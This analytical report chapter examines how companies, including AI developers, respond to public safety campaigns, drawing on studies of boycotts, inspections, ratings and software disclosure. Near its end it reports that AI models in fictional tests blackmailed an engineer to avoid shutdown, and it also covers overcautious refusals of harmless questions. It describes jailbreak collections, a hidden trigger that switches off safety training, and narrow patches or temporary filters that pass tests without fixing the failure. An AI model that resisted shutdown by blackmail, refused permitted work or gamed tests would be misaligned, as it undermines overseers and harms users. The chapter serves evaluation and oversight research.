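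In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), the sociologist Brayden King examined boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of coverage, and the coverage had a larger effect if the company's reputation had already declined.

Bad publicity and lost money are separate threats. King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, measured bad publicity by national press coverage and lost money by falls in share price. Large firms were vulnerable to both. Highly regarded firms attracted more coverage, but their share prices fell less at first. Celebrity endorsements and public demonstrations also brought coverage but did not affect share prices. King cites estimates that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession, although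 boycotts that reach the national papers are not typical.

On this account, a large AI company that has recently had bad press is the most likely to concede. A little-known maker of companion chatbots has no reputation to protect and will probably ignore the report. If a company does concede, it will probably do so while the story is still in the news. King has since suggested, in remarks published by the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, that with so many companies now under attack, a target might do better to "wait it out".

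Companies sometimes respond to bad publicity with broader concessions. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement it considered racist. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and announced a 35% increase in its budget for spending with minority businesses.

A company can also answer the threat to its reputation without addressing the complaint. In *Keeping up Appearances*, McDonnell and King (2013) paired 221 boycotted firms with similar firms that weren't boycotted, and counted each firm's press releases about good works such as charity or environmental protection. After the boycott began, the boycotted firms' count rose by more than half relative to the other firms. Among the boycotted firms, each additional newspaper article about the boycott was associated with a 12% higher rate of these press releases. McDonnell and King think companies use them to dilute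 the bad publicity without conceding that the activists are right. An AI company would be doing this if it answered a report on its chatbot's dangerous dieting advice by announcing a grant for digital literacy.

The study counted press releases, so it can't show whether the firms also fixed the problem. McDonnell and King also suggest that a company that makes such displays often enough can gradually change in character.

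It is less clear whether a reputation for safety protects an AI developer from public pressure or makes it more vulnerable. McDonnell and King found that the most admired firms reacted less if they had already publicised a lot of good works, presumably because they felt protected. By contrast, Baron describes how the oil company BP promoted itself as environmentally responsible, which a Greenpeace campaigner said gave the group a reason to hold BP to its implicit promises. In 2002 BP left a lobbying group that wanted to open an Arctic wildlife refuge to drilling. Both effects could apply to the same AI developer, which might dismiss an ordinary complaint but have more trouble with one that quoted its own policies. *Fake Friend* was the second kind of complaint, because it asked OpenAI to enforce its existing rules.

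### Policies without practice

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations often adopt departments, programmes and procedures because society expects them, whether or not they help with the work. Because the expected procedures can interfere with the work, organisations let their actual practices differ from their official ones, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers publicly maintain the official policy, let staff do the job as they see fit, and avoid inspections that would reveal the difference. Outsiders such as accrediting bodies and trustees tend to accept credentials and stated goals at face value.

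Decoupling is easiest where outsiders can't judge the product. Meyer and Rowan note that customers and governments can inspect each car a manufacturer makes, but nobody can so easily discredit a school's graduates. Chatbots are somewhere in between. Anyone can test one with a list of prompts, but its answers vary, and a sample of 1,200 answers may miss an important failure.

Meyer and Rowan's argument implies that a publicly criticized AI company will readily publish a policy, appoint an advisory council or open a reporting form, but will be much less willing to accept a test that outsiders can check. OpenAI's form for European users may be an example, because 20 reports of harmful answers received one reply, but an overworked complaints team would have produced the same result.

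A policy adopted for show can still change what a company does. Meyer and Rowan observed that people who publicly commit themselves to an official policy also commit themselves to making things work "backstage". They offered a theory with examples, mostly from schools and hospitals, and took no position on whether organisations do worse overall when their practice is decoupled from their official policy. A new safety policy is therefore weak evidence that a model is safer, but it isn't evidence of bad faith.

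### Effort follows measurement

Companies can respond narrowly even when they are not concerned about appearances. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied how to pay someone who has several duties when the employer can measure only some of them. In one of their examples, a teacher divides her effort between basic skills, which appear in a standardised test, and higher-order thinking, which does not. A bonus for test scores makes her work harder on basic skills, but she may spend less time on higher-order thinking as a result.

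In their model, the best rate for the bonus depends on this quantity:

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the tested and untested work. C₁₂ measures how much harder the teacher finds further effort on one kind of work as she puts more into the other, and C₂₂ measures how quickly the untested work gets harder as she does more of it. If the two kinds compete for her time, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should be smaller, or zero if the untested work is valuable enough. Holmstrom and Milgrom use similar reasoning to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom reward finishing on time, though delays are common and disruptive. A builder with such a bonus would neglect attention to detail, which the homeowner can't measure.

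A campaign group that publishes scores is in effect offering an AI company this kind of bonus. If the group tests chatbots with single, explicit questions about suicide, engineers with a month to spare will work on those and give less attention to long conversations that gradually turn to the subject. Common Sense Media's tests in 2025 found that chatbots handled explicit questions better than long conversations, though long conversations are probably also harder to make safe. On this theory, any company that cares about its score will respond, and the improvement will be real but confined to what the test measures.

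The prediction reverses when C₁₂ is negative, meaning that work on the tested problem makes the untested one easier. If a company builds a detector for distressed users so that it can pass a test about suicide, it might be able to use the same detector for eating disorders with little extra work. Rewarding work on the tested problem would then improve safety on both. Whether a given correction to a model has this effect is a technical question outside the theory's scope.

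As a remedy, Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that firms give easily measured tasks to one person and hard-to-measure tasks to another. An AI company could have one team repair the failures that campaigners report and another work on weaknesses that nobody has tested for yet.

### When a general fix pays: an illustration

The following numbers are invented. A campaign group has shown that a chatbot gives dangerous dieting advice. The company can block the published prompts, or it can spend $2 million more to retrain the model to handle the whole subject better. Failing a retest would cost the company $10 million in lost business and legal trouble. Retraining lowers the chance of failing from 0.7 to 0.2.

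If p is the chance that anyone runs a retest, the general fix saves the company p × 0.5 × $10 million on average, or $5 million times p. That exceeds the extra $2 million only if p is above 0.4. The general formula is:

threshold = extra cost ÷ (fall in the chance of failing × cost of failing)

| Situation | Extra cost | Fall in chance of failing | Cost of failing | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
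| Starting case | $2m | 0.5 | $10m | 0.4 |
| Unpredictable questions | $2m | 0.8 | $10m | 0.25 |
| Same questions as last time | $2m | 0.1 | $10m | 2.0 |
| Bigger penalty | $2m | 0.5 | $25m | 0.16 |
| Press loses interest | $2m | 0.5 | $3m | 1.33 |
| Known date, temporary filter | $1.5m | 0.1 | $10m | 1.5 |

A probability can't exceed 1, so if the threshold is above 1, the company never has a financial reason to choose the better, general fix. This happens, for instance, when the group reuses its published prompts, because the narrow patch then passes nearly as often as the general fix.

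A known date makes the retest certain, which on its own would justify the general fix, but it also allows a temporary measure. Suppose a strict filter, switched on for the week of the test, costs $0.5 million more than the narrow patch and lowers the chance of failing by 0.4. The general fix costs $1.5 million more than the filter and lowers the chance by only another 0.1, which is worth $1 million. The company therefore chooses the filter and turns it off the following week, much as English hospitals seemed to get cleaner for inspections. If the group instead promises a retest at some point in the year without naming the week, the company would have to run the filter for months, which would annoy its customers.

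Repeated retests matter even more than certainty. If the group retests four times while the fix is in place, and each failure costs the full $10 million, the general fix saves $20 million on average.

A group with little money may do better to announce the subject of a retest than to keep it secret. Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, compares exams to speed traps. When there are few police, announcing where they are at least stops speeding on those roads, but when there are many police or fines are high, secrecy makes drivers obey the law everywhere.

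The same holds in the example. Suppose the chatbot fails on five subjects, each with the costs of the starting case, and the group can afford one retest. If the group keeps the subject secret, each subject has a 0.2 chance of being retested, which is below the threshold of 0.4, so the company makes no general fixes. If the group names the subject but not the date or the wording, the company makes a general fix for that subject. If the group can afford three retests and keeps the subjects secret, each subject's chance rises to 0.6 and the company makes general fixes for all five. With a single secret retest, tripling the penalty to $30 million would also lead the company to fix all five.

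### Divided companies and failures without a fix

The calculation assumes that somebody in the company weighs the $2 million against the $10 million. Shell had no such person during the Brent Spar campaign. In May 1995, the worker representatives on Shell Germany's supervisory board expressed "concern and outrage" at the plan to sink the platform. Shell Germany later suggested that the project could stop, while Shell UK kept towing the platform out to sea. In an AI company, the team that trains the model might bear the cost of a general fix and the delay to its next release, while the legal and sales departments bear the cost of a failed retest. The company might then not make the fix even if a retest were certain.

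Internal divisions can also favour a general fix. Meyer and Rowan noted that units inside an organisation gain power when they do well on outside assessments. Safety staff could use a hostile report in a similar way, to win an argument they had been losing. If they have already designed the general fix and need only $0.5 million to finish it, the threshold in the starting case drops from 0.4 to 0.1. The company would then produce a broad improvement within weeks of the report, and observers would probably credit the campaigners with work the staff had begun long before. Companies seldom publish their internal arguments, so it is hard to know how often this happens.

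Some failures also have no known general fix. If the engineers think retraining has only a three-in-ten chance of working, it lowers the chance of failure by an expected 0.15 rather than 0.5, and the threshold rises to 1.33. A narrow patch is then the sensible choice on cost alone, and the alternatives may be to withdraw the feature or warn users about it. A bigger penalty can't make a company use a technique that nobody has found, though it can make withdrawal more attractive or persuade the company to pay for research.

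A narrow patch alone therefore doesn't show why the company made it. The company may have been protecting its image or fixing only what it expected to be tested, or its engineers may not have known how to fix the problem more generally. That last explanation is much less convincing if a competitor's chatbot handles the same questions when they are reworded.

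## Statistical studies of publicity and disclosure in other industries

These theories are easier to test in industries where someone already counts companies' failures. Economists and sociologists have done so with data on workplace inspections, restaurant hygiene scores, toxic emissions and software flaws, often covering hundreds or thousands of firms. Apart from the work on boycotts, these studies examine official publicity or ongoing systems of ratings or disclosure, which probably put more pressure on companies than a single campaign report like *Fake Friend*.

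### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The most convincing evidence concerns press releases from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace-safety rules in 29 American states. In May 2009 OSHA headquarters told regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The releases named the employer, listed the violations and implied that the employer was endangering its workers. Local newspapers and trade magazines often reported on the releases.

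In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2017) used regression discontinuity to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of being a bad employer. A workplace fined $41,000 was probably about as dangerous as one fined $39,000, but it was much more likely to appear in the newspaper because its fine was above OSHA's cutoff for publicity. OSHA had never announced the cutoff, so employers couldn't aim to stay just under it. Johnson took about 1,000 inspections with penalties within $10,000 of the cutoff, then looked at what inspectors found in 21,589 inspections over the next three years at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 km.

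In Johnson's main estimate, neighbours of workplaces just above the cutoff had 0.45 fewer violations per inspection than neighbours of those just below it. But the regional offices followed the rule loosely, and crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. To estimate the effect of an actual release, Johnson divided one figure by the other:

0.45 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations

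The neighbours of workplaces below the cutoff averaged 2.36 violations, so this is a fall of 73%. Before the division, the difference between the two groups was only 19%. The division is standard practice, but it magnifies any error in the 0.45 and assumes that crossing the cutoff changed only the chance of a press release. To test for other explanations, Johnson repeated the analysis with arbitrary cutoffs, at which OSHA's policy did not change, and the effect disappeared.

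The improvement lasted, with neighbours of workplaces above the cutoff having 0.55 fewer violations in the first six months and 0.79 fewer in the third year. OSHA kept the policy going throughout, which presumably kept the threat credible. The improvement also went beyond the hazards in the news, since the types of violation that inspectors had found at the penalised workplace fell no more than other types did. Serious accidents seem to have fallen too. Inspections prompted by a death, or by injuries that put three or more workers in hospital, dropped by 47% near workplaces above the cutoff, but this estimate is much less certain because there were so few accidents.

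Most of these results concern the neighbours of the publicised employer. Publicised workplaces also appeared to improve, but OSHA had reinspected so few of them that Johnson called the finding suggestive. This somewhat limits how useful the results are to a campaign group, because the company it names is the one it most wants to change.

Johnson's estimate of how many inspections one release was worth grew between drafts. In 2017 he counted only workplaces within 5 km and arrived at 40 or more. In the published version, Johnson (2020) put it at 210. Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* (2020) gives the working. In the three years after a release, OSHA carries out about 311 inspections of workplaces in the same industry within 31 miles. Violations at those workplaces fall by about 30%, whereas an ordinary inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 48%:

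311 × 0.30 ÷ 0.48 ≈ 194

Rounding probably explains the gap between 194 and 210. The calculation assumes that an ordinary OSHA inspection improves only the inspected workplace. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections*, a study of OSHA's targeted inspections, supports this assumption. It found only small, statistically insignificant declines in injuries at nearby workplaces. So the publicity, rather than the inspections themselves, appears to have changed the neighbours' behaviour.

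Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, told Safety+Health that too many other things affect safety to credit a press release, and that he doubted the effect would last. Johnson's method addresses much of this, because those other things should be about the same for employers fined just under and just over $40,000. Foulke's objection to which employers got publicity is harder to answer. An employer with a hundred minor violations and a $5,000 fine never got a press release, though it might have had the worse safety problem. Campaigners who publicise a chatbot's most shocking answers may similarly overlook its more common, less striking failures.

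A press release led to 3.9 fewer violations at neighbouring workplaces where unions were relatively common, but had no detectable effect where unions were weak. Johnson's explanation is that employers feared what their workers might do with the news. Customers can exert similar pressure. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy describes how Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after a press release about it. Workplaces in a different industry from the one named in a release did not improve, however close they were to it.

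According to Safety+Health, the Trump administration discontinued the policy. Johnson's data end in 2013, so they can't show whether employers returned to their earlier practices after the releases stopped.

### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurants

Over three evenings in November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later the county's supervisors voted unanimously to make restaurants display their inspection results, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors already scored every restaurant out of 100. Now they also issued a card for the window, with an A for 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. This demonstration of failures came from journalists rather than campaigners, and it led to a lasting public rule within two months. The change was quick partly because the inspections already existed.

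In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie examined inspection scores and tax records for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Where cities made hygiene grade cards compulsory, scores rose by an average of 4.4 points, or 5.3%. Before the cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue didn't depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and fell by 1% at those with a C. The improvement in recorded grades also lasted. The Transparency Policy Project reports that 58% of restaurants got an A when the programme began and 83% did by 2003.

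Some of the rise in scores was probably due to leniency. After the cards were introduced, the previously smooth distribution of scores had a tall spike at exactly 90. Jin and Leslie thought inspectors were overlooking a violation or two when a restaurant would otherwise have just missed an A. As evidence that kitchens had also become cleaner, they used hospital records to estimate that compulsory cards had reduced admissions for food-related illness by 20%.

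Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grading after Jin and Leslie's paper came out in 2003, and officials or commentators cited its health finding in 61% of the debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) reviewed in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. Ho and his colleagues had also relied on the finding when planning a trial of grading in Seattle. Jin and Leslie had used hospital records from 1995 to 1999. When Ho and his colleagues collected records for 1983 to 2009, the finding no longer held.

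Shortly before Los Angeles introduced the cards, Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, mostly because of contaminated eggs from a single ranch. Cases were already falling by 1998, even in counties that had not changed how they graded restaurants. That year, reported salmonella cases fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, much of which had escaped the outbreak. When Ho and colleagues applied the same method to the rest of Southern California, as if it had also introduced the cards, they found an equally large "effect" there.

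There was also a mistake in the statistical model. Jin and Leslie's reasoning called for the following comparison, with other digestive illnesses as a check on general trends in hospital admissions:

effect of grades = (change in food-related illness in Los Angeles − change elsewhere) − (change in other digestive illness in Los Angeles − change elsewhere)

Their model instead assumed that both kinds of illness followed a single trend outside Los Angeles, although food-related illness was falling there and other digestive illness was rising. Measured in logarithms, food-related illness fell by 0.19 in both Los Angeles and the rest of Southern California, while other digestive illness rose by 0.08 in Los Angeles and 0.09 in the rest of the region. The correct calculation is therefore (−0.19 + 0.19) − (0.08 − 0.09), or about zero. The faulty model gives −0.28 on the same records, which would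 be a fall of roughly a quarter.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the inspection scores or the revenue figures, so those findings stand. But the hospital records were Jin and Leslie's main evidence that the better scores meant cleaner kitchens. Without that evidence, it is much less clear how much of the improvement in scores came from better hygiene and how much from more lenient grading by inspectors.

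Chatbot grading could run into the same problems. If a testing body announces a pass mark, a cluster of products just above it may reflect the grading as much as the products, especially when people judge borderline answers by hand. A better score also doesn't necessarily mean that fewer teenagers are harmed, and harm is measured far less often. The comparison-group error could recur too, with a general improvement in new models mistaken for the effect of a campaign, just as the end of an egg scare was mistaken for the effect of a card in the window.

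Leslie was cautious about extending the idea to other fields. He worried that health insurers with a report card "might start modifying their behavior to get the best grade", even if the criteria were wrong (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005).

### Ratings of polluters

KLD Research & Analytics rated American companies on their social and environmental conduct, mainly for investors who wanted to avoid the worst ones. In *Shamed and Able* (2007), Chatterji and Toffel studied more than 650 firms in a natural experiment created when a major rating agency of this kind began covering companies it had not rated before. They expected and found the largest improvements at poorly rated firms that could improve cheaply. In the published version, *How firms respond to being rated* (2010), they also expected a stronger response from firms with more to gain. Chicago Booth's *One Way to Tame Polluters*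 reports more generally that poorly rated companies tend to cut their toxic emissions more than companies with good ratings or none.

Private ratings are closer to a campaign group's reports than OSHA's press releases are, because a private rater cannot fine anyone. The evidence from them is weaker, though, because a bad rating, like a chatbot's worst test score, is often partly bad luck, and the next result would tend to be better anyway. Companies also report their own toxic emissions to the government, so some of the improvement could come from changes in reporting rather than lower emissions.

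Chatterji, Levine and Toffel checked KLD's ratings against pollution records and found that its "concerns" summarised past performance fairly well, but its "strengths" did not accurately predict later pollution or violations. Firms with more concerns later polluted slightly more than others. This is consistent with the finding that poorly rated firms improved most, since a firm can make the biggest cuts and still pollute more than average.

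Praise may even do harm. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes a study of KLD's first ratings, from the early 1990s, in which favourably rated firms did worse afterwards. So a group that names the safest chatbot in its report, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate did in March 2026, has some reason to retest that chatbot as well as the others.

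Sharkey and Bromley (2015) studied whether KLD's ratings affected companies it had not rated. As KLD rated more of their peers, unrated manufacturers cut their emissions too, but only in highly regulated industries. Managers there may have expected to be rated soon. If the same holds for AI, a report on one chatbot will influence untested competitors more where regulators are already active.

### How often boycotts succeed

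Boycotts are the closest match in this literature to an advocacy-led campaign against a named company. King found that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts won some concession, but the rate for all boycotts is probably lower. Suppose newspapers report 160 boycotts, of which 40 succeed, and another 340 go unreported, of which 10 succeed. The success rate would be 25% among the reported boycotts and 10% overall.

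A concession is also an early and generous measure of success. It could be a promise, a withdrawn advertisement or a change in how the company does business, and a count made at the time can't show which concessions lasted. A plain success rate also has no comparison group, so it includes companies that would have given way to a lawsuit or dropped the practice anyway. The one-quarter rate is therefore best read as a rough upper estimate of how often a well-publicised campaign produces a lasting change.

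### Software flaws and the disclosure deadline

Like campaigners, security researchers who find a flaw in a program must choose between telling only the vendor and publishing at once. A vendor told privately may not act on the report for months. Publishing at once forces the vendor to hurry, but criminals can use the flaw before a patch exists.

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, measured how publicly disclosing a software flaw affects whether and when vendors patch it. They combined records from SecurityFocus, a security website, and CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports of flaws to vendors. Disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch a flaw, and instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster. They were slower to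 patch flaws that CERT/CC had not handled, perhaps because the centre had better contacts and its analysis was useful to vendors.

Researchers do not choose at random which flaws to publish, which could bias Arora and colleagues' estimate. The blog Shape of Code (2016) plotted how long flaws in the same team's data, from 2001 to 2003, went without a patch, and used the curve to question the common belief that publicity speeds vendors up. But a simple plot can mislead. If researchers keep the most dangerous flaws private, and vendors fix dangerous flaws first, private reports will seem to get faster results even if publicity does help. Arora and colleagues' estimate is the better guide, but it depends on how well they accounted for such differences. It also measures only how soon a patch arrived, so a patch that left a close variant of the flaw open would count the same as a thorough one.

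The usual compromise is a disclosure deadline. The finder reports the flaw to the vendor privately and gives a date for publishing the details, whether or not a patch is ready. If the vendor releases a patch earlier, the details normally come out with it or soon after. CERT/CC normally allows 45 days, and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90. Since July 2025 Project Zero has also announced, within about a week of each report, which product is affected and when the deadline expires. These announcements don't describe the flaw, but they put some public pressure on the vendor from the start.

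A campaign group could give a chatbot company a deadline before publishing a flaw, but it would have to adapt the practice. Keeping a software flaw secret protects users because criminals need the details to attack them. A chatbot that gives a 13-year-old dangerous dieting advice can do harm without an attacker, and parents remain uninformed while the flaw is secret. This is a reason for a short deadline, especially since users of a hosted chatbot have no patch to install. Flaws that help people plan violence are more like software flaws, so a longer deadline is easier to defend for them.

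After private notice, the company can also block the reported prompts and nothing else. To check for this, a group with 100 prompts that produce harmful answers could send 30 to the company with a 45-day deadline, run all 100 on the last day, and publish separate results for the 30 and the other 70. If the chatbot now fails on 2 of the 30 and 50 of the 70, the company has made a narrow patch. If it fails on 2 of the 30 and 6 of the 70, the fix reached well beyond the reported prompts.

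The deadline itself probably accounts for much of the effect, given how few replies the Center for Countering Digital Hate got from OpenAI's reporting form. AI also lacks a coordinator with CERT/CC's standing. The shared reporting system that Longpre and colleagues propose would be the closest equivalent.

### The conditions under which publicity worked

These cases differ in how measurable the problem was, how often someone checked it, whether the public knew which firm was responsible, and what the firm stood to lose.

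| Case | Measure | Repeated inspection | Named firm | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace press releases | Breaches of written rules | Yes, but seldom at any one site | Yes | Fines, and pressure from workers |
| Restaurant grades | Score out of 100 | About twice a year | Yes, in the window | Lost customers |
| Environmental ratings | Toxic emissions | Regular reporting | Yes | Investors stay away |
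| Software flaws | Whether a patch exists | Anyone can check | Yes | Attacks on customers |
| Boycotts | Varies | Seldom | Yes | Bad press, sometimes lost sales |
| Large chatbots | Share of harmful answers, which varies with the tester | Irregular | Yes | Bad press, lawsuits, possible new laws |
| AI toys | Share of harmful answers, which varies with the tester | Irregular | The brand, but not always the model supplier | Lost sales or withdrawal from shops |

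No study varied these conditions one at a time, so it's hard to say which matter most. The evidence is strongest for the penalty, because OSHA's releases worked only where unions were strong. Frequent inspection may matter less than it seems, because employers responded to news about a neighbour even though OSHA and its state counterparts visit under 1% of workplaces a year.

As in these other industries, publicity about large chatbots such as ChatGPT identifies a company, which faces some of the same penalty. But there is no agreed measure of chatbot safety, since the share of harmful answers depends on who wrote the prompts and who judged the replies, and a company can dispute both. A fixed child-safety benchmark like KORA is closer to a restaurant hygiene score, and companies have the same temptation to prepare for the test. The comparison is weakest for small companion apps, because their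 makers may have no reputation to lose and can reopen under another name.

It is also unclear whether customers leave. Los Angeles diners could go to a nearby restaurant with an A in the window, but a teenager who likes a chatbot may not care about its safety score, and a parent who does care may not know which chatbot she uses. Companies that buy models for their own products are better placed to act, as Starbucks was with its flavouring supplier.

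Repeated inspection is the condition campaigners can most easily meet themselves. Rerunning a few hundred prompts each quarter costs far less than sending inspectors to factories, and they don't need anyone's permission.

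## Experiments on how far a correction to a model reaches

The meaning of a better score on a retest depends partly on what the company changed. A typical chatbot first runs the user's message through a filter. The software then adds the message to the earlier conversation and the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. The model converts all this text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to write an answer piece by piece. Another filter may check the answer before the user sees it. A company can make a correction at any of these points.

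### Six ways to correct a chatbot

The quickest correction is a list of forbidden phrases or topics, which an engineer can extend within hours. Blocking a phrase catches little beyond the listed words, so misspellings and translations often get through. Blocking a topic catches more, but it also stops harmless questions about that topic.

A company can instead filter messages with a classifier, a smaller model that judges whether a request or an answer is harmful. Classifiers can catch requests that share no words with the original. Adjusting an existing classifier might take a day, but training one for a new subject takes longer because it needs examples. Anthropic uses classifiers to detect restricted biology requests to its Fable 5 model, and the product sends those requests to a less capable model. Classifiers can also miss harmful content. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is getting better at knowing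 when you need real human support* quotes OpenAI as saying this usually happens because the classifier "underestimates the severity of what it's seeing".

Rewriting the system prompt is nearly as fast as blocking a phrase, and it affects every conversation at once. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT flatter its users and validate their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on a Friday and changed the system prompt late that Sunday. But models don't always follow written instructions. In *SkillSecurer* (2026), a test of AI agents, added instructions cut failures from 13 of 30 runs to 3, but one model still ran a script without showing the warning its new instructions required.

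Further training changes the model itself and usually takes weeks. It can shift behaviour over a range of prompts, but it can also miss the cause of a failure or create a new failure. *Patcher* (2026) describes models with a hidden trigger that switches off their safety training. A developer who corrects only the prompt a user reported can leave the trigger working everywhere else. OpenAI thinks the flattery came from several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own.

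Engineers can also correct a model without changing its weights by editing its activations, the numbers it computes while answering. Researchers have found patterns in these numbers that accompany refusals, and adding such a pattern makes a refusal more likely. Engineers can apply a pattern as soon as they have calculated it, but they need access to the model's internals. The failure persists if they add too little of the pattern, and the model refuses harmless requests as well if they add too much.

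Finally, the company can replace the model. After the flattering update, OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the previous version. A rollback removes everything the new version added, good and bad, and brings back any faults the old one had. A company can also switch models for only some conversations. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* describes a plan to send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. This helps only if the software recognises the conversation as sensitive.

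### Close variants and harmless neighbours

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) measured how far repairs by activation editing reach. They began with 27,870 prompts from 37 public collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's guardrails. After discarding duplicates and weak examples, they gave the remaining 15,314 to eight openly available models. They used a classifier and an automated ranking to find the worst answers, then chose 50 per model by hand. In each of these 400 failures, a model had given usable help with weapons, hacking, fraud or other crimes.

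For each failure they wanted to repair, the researchers had a language model write 29 similar prompts. Nineteen were harmful variants of the original, made by paraphrasing it, translating it, or changing its punctuation, capitals or spelling. The other ten were harmless. Five kept the structure of the request but asked about something innocent, and five used its alarming words in an innocent question. A precise repair would make the repaired model refuse the original and all nineteen variants, and still answer the ten harmless prompts.

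Canesse and colleagues tried four editing methods on four small models and then on the much larger Llama-4-Scout, so they attempted repairs on 250 of the 400 failures. AST pushes the model towards refusal on every prompt. CAST does so only when a prompt resembles known harmful ones, and AlphaSteer and AdaSteer adjust the push to suit each prompt.

| Repair | Harmful prompts refused, small models | Harmless prompts answered, small models | Harmful prompts refused, Llama-4-Scout | Harmless prompts answered, Llama-4-Scout |
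|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 98.4% | 18.0% | 98.6% |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8% | 89.7% | 79.7% | 74.8% |
| AdaSteer | 85.3% | 83.1% | 73.6% | 84.2% |
| AST | 90.2% | 51.5% | 62.5% | 94.5% |
| CAST | 72.5% | 80.3% | 44.6% | 94.6% |

All four methods reached well beyond the original prompts, but they had side effects. On the small models, AST stopped more harmful requests than the other three methods, but it also refused nearly half the harmless ones, including 72% on Gemma 4B. The methods ranked very differently on Llama-4-Scout, where AST did little damage and AlphaSteer refused a quarter of the harmless prompts. Results for a repair on one model evidently don't carry over to another.

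Even with no repair, the small models refused 30% of the reworded harmful prompts, although every original prompt had produced a failure. Some failures therefore depend on the exact wording. A campaign group that retests a chatbot with new wording will probably see an improvement even if the company has done nothing, unless the group also used the new wording in its first test.

Three of the four methods learned from about 1,500 harmful prompts, and the researchers tuned all four on the same kinds of variants that they later used in the test. A company in a hurry might not do the same, and a repair that its engineers built from a dozen published prompts would probably reach less far.

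### A fix that passes the published test: an illustration

In this example with invented counts, a campaign group publishes 50 prompts that got dangerous dieting advice from a chatbot. It has also tested 200 reworded versions and 100 harmless questions about food and weight, which it does not publish. The company adds a filter, and three months later the group reruns all three sets.

| Prompts | Before the fix | After the fix |
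|---|---|---|
| 50 published prompts: harmful answers | 50 | 3 |
| 200 reworded prompts: harmful answers | 130 | 104 |
| 100 harmless questions: refusals | 2 | 31 |

The company could truthfully announce that harmful answers to the published prompts fell by 94%. On the reworded prompts, they fell from 65% to 52%, a drop of only a fifth. If the group had not run the reworded prompts before the fix, it might have compared the 52% with the original 100% and concluded that the fix had removed nearly half the problem. The filter also blocked 29 more harmless questions, some of which might come from people trying to recover from an eating disorder.

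### Overcorrection

A repair that makes a model refuse harmless requests is an overcorrection. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) lists two standard tests for it, XSTest and OR-Bench, whose prompts sound risky but are safe in context. Canesse and colleagues found two kinds of overcorrection. Some repairs made a model refuse harmless questions that contained alarming words, while AlphaSteer, applied to one Llama model, mostly caused refusals of harmless questions that had the same form as a harmful one. Corrections can also go too far without causing refusals, as when Google tried to make Gemini's images of people more diverse and the model produced historically absurd pictures.

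Ordinary ability tests can miss the damage. CAST lowered one of the Llama models' scores on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, by only 0.07 percentage points, but the share of harmless neighbours that the model answered fell by 26 points.

Companies sometimes overcorrect on purpose. Anthropic expected its biology filter to block many legitimate questions and accepted this because misuse of biology could be catastrophic. It later worked to narrow the filter. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's safeguards cut its score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%. Blocking legitimate questions is harder to justify for a chatbot that teenagers ask about self-harm. A demonstration that uses only harmful prompts can't detect overcorrection, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

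### Training on the published test

In 2025 Anthropic publicised that models from several developers would, in fictional scenarios, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Its own Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's comparison of ways to correct this in its models. The experiments mostly used Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model from the same family, and a set of scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these scenarios.

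The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the blackmail test in which the model behaved well, which lowered the rate of bad behaviour only to 15%. When the example answers also explained why the behaviour was right, the rate fell to 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which a user has an ethical problem and the model gives advice, produced the same improvement even though they look nothing like the blackmail test. The model trained on these examples also did best on a broader check of its behaviour, while training on close copies of the test did not improve performance on that check.

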